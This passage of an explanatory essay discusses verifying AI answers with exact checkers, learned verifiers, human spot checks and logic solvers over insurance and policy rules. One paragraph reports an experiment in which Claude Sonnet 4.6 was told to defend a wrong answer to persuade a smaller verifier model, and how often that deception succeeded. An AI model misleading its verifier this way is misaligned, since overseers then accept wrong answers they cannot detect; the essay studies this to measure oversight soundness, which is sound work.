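The model trained only on answers is the most accurate, but its users can't tell which two answers in 1,000 are wrong. With the last model, they can be certain of the 960 answers in 1,000 that the verifier accepts. The verifier rejects the other 40, about 26 of which are right. For most serious uses, the last model with its verifier is better.

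The main drawback is that someone has to write a verifier for each task, and in these experiments each task also needed its own training. For Horn problems a verifier is easy to write, because a program can check a derivation line by line. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which applies interactive proofs to AI safety, also describes a weaker guarantee, called an argument, that holds only against provers with limited computing time.

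### When the checker can be wrong

Many tasks have no exact verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of deciding whether code meets a specification written in English. They train a second network as the verifier. Most machine learning minimises average error, but safety calls for training it to minimise worst-case error, which in practice can be measured only on the available examples. *Position* (2026), which argues for exact checkers, objects that a learned judge makes soundness probabilistic and that even strong judges accept too many wrong answers.

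Recent measurements support this objection. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports how often verifier models accepted right and wrong first answers that the prover never changed. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of expert-level questions from many fields.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
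| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54.2% | 4.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |

In the last row, the verifier's acceptance of an answer was no evidence that it was right. The researchers suggest that the verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check answers to such hard questions. The same pair of models did well on GPQA Diamond, so a verifier's measured reliability depends on the problems used to test it, as a reasoner's does.

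They also told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted it in 6.1 per cent of 198 attempts, and in 9.1 per cent when the prompt also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed it to stay convincing. That is a fairly good result, but it covers only two ways of deceiving one verifier, and a soundness bound would have to cover every way of deceiving the verifier.

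The theoretical part of the same work treats a person as the verifier. For example, a model might propose a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, one of which is that no speaker is in two rooms at once. The organiser checks requirements one at a time, choosing each at random. If the schedule breaks one requirement, each check has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so an organiser who makes no mistakes needs 299 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. If the organiser carries out only 90 per cent of the checks correctly, the number rises to 332.

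Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss a broken requirement about 1 per cent of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent. Random checks are more useful when a wrong answer fails a large share of them. For example, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a quick test for the multiplication of two tables of numbers that catches a wrong product at least half the time. Using assumed figures for human reliability, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate that five such tests would miss at most 3.3 per cent of wrong products, while a person who redoes the whole multiplication would miss 6.2 per cent.

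No people took part in the study, so it is still unclear how reliably people would carry out such checks. The researchers cite a discouraging 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges' opinions of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Checking a claim against a long policy

An insurer might use a model to decide travel claims under an 80-page policy. If paying an invalid claim costs £200, and a person can review the claim correctly for £10, leaving the decision to the model makes sense when its chance of wrongly paying is below 5 per cent. For a £20,000 claim, the chance would have to be below 0.05 per cent, and supporting that figure would take about 6,000 test claims without a failure. Wrongly refusing a valid claim also has costs, and the insurer has to measure those errors separately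 because a single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error.

A learned reasoner is therefore good enough for small claims that resemble the tested ones, particularly if customers can appeal. But claimants have a reason to learn which wordings succeed, which could change the error rate. The insurer can keep its estimate of that rate up to date by having people review a random sample of live claims. It should use an exact program for large sums or for rules with many layers of exceptions.

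Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested this division of labour in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*. A language model translated each policy into logical rules once. For each new case, another model extracted the facts, and a solver worked out what followed from them. The table compares this method with giving the model the whole policy and asking for the answer. The figures are for GPT-OSS-120B.

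| Rules | Model alone | Model and solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 38% | 100% |
| Income tax | 7% | 31% |
| Basketball player transactions | 25% | 48% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% | 96% |

When the researchers reworded the airline questions, the model alone dropped to 27 per cent, while the combined system stayed at 98 per cent. The comparison may understate the model's ability because its answers to the airline questions averaged only about 60 tokens. A longer reasoning trace or a newer model might narrow the gap.

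The tax result shows a limit to how much the solver helps. All four models in the study scored exactly 31 per cent with the solver, which suggests a shared cause. The most likely one is a fault in the translated rules, since Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their translations. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes how such faults go unnoticed. If a translation turns "more than" into "less than", the solver may still return the same verdict on a test problem as it would with the correct translation.

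The model can also extract the facts incorrectly. If a claim depends on ten facts and the model has an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, it gets all ten right about 90 per cent of the time. The solver can't correct a wrong fact, but the insurer can show the ten facts to the claimant, who will probably notice a wrong date sooner than a mistake in an 80-page argument.

Some premises cannot be captured by formal rules, such as "the traveller took reasonable care of the luggage". In the workplace conduct test, where nearly everything depended on such judgments, the solver added nothing. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) review confidentiality agreements by having a language model answer narrow questions about the contract and a program apply the company's rules to the answers.

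The insurer could likewise run the solver twice, once assuming that the traveller took reasonable care and once assuming the opposite. Only if the outcomes differ does a person need to decide whether the traveller took reasonable care, and they should have the evidence on that question in front of them.

A policy may also be ambiguous. In 94 of the 300 airline cases, the solver found more than one permissible answer because the rules didn't specify which bag travelled free. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) proposes a way to find such passages in advance. A model translates the same text several times, and a solver checks whether the versions are equivalent. If the versions keep differing in meaning, the text probably has more than one reading, and its writers should clarify it.

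### People without proofs of soundness

People trust judges, accountants and claims handlers with important decisions even though nobody has proved that they reason soundly, so the lack of such a proof is not enough reason to reject a model. People can do badly at this kind of work. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied policies that control access to cloud computing systems. On the hardest task, reviewers were right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when they had a tool that computes exactly what a policy allows and then summarises it.

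We also trust people based on their record, which has the same statistical limits as a model's. But a human expert's mistakes usually affect only that expert's own cases, and a colleague may well notice them. If an insurer sends every claim to one model, the model's systematic errors affect all of them. A dishonest claimant might also be able to test a thousand wordings on a copy of the model, which nobody can do with a claims handler.

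People also usually have outside checks on their work when much is at stake. Auditors check accountants, appeals courts review trial courts, and referees review mathematicians' proofs. Institutions can check a model in similar ways, so a fair comparison gives people and models the same cases and the same checks. If the model makes fewer costly mistakes on a random sample of live claims, the lack of a soundness proof is a weak reason to prefer the people. The insurer would have to keep sampling, because a new version of the model or a new kind of claim could reverse the result.
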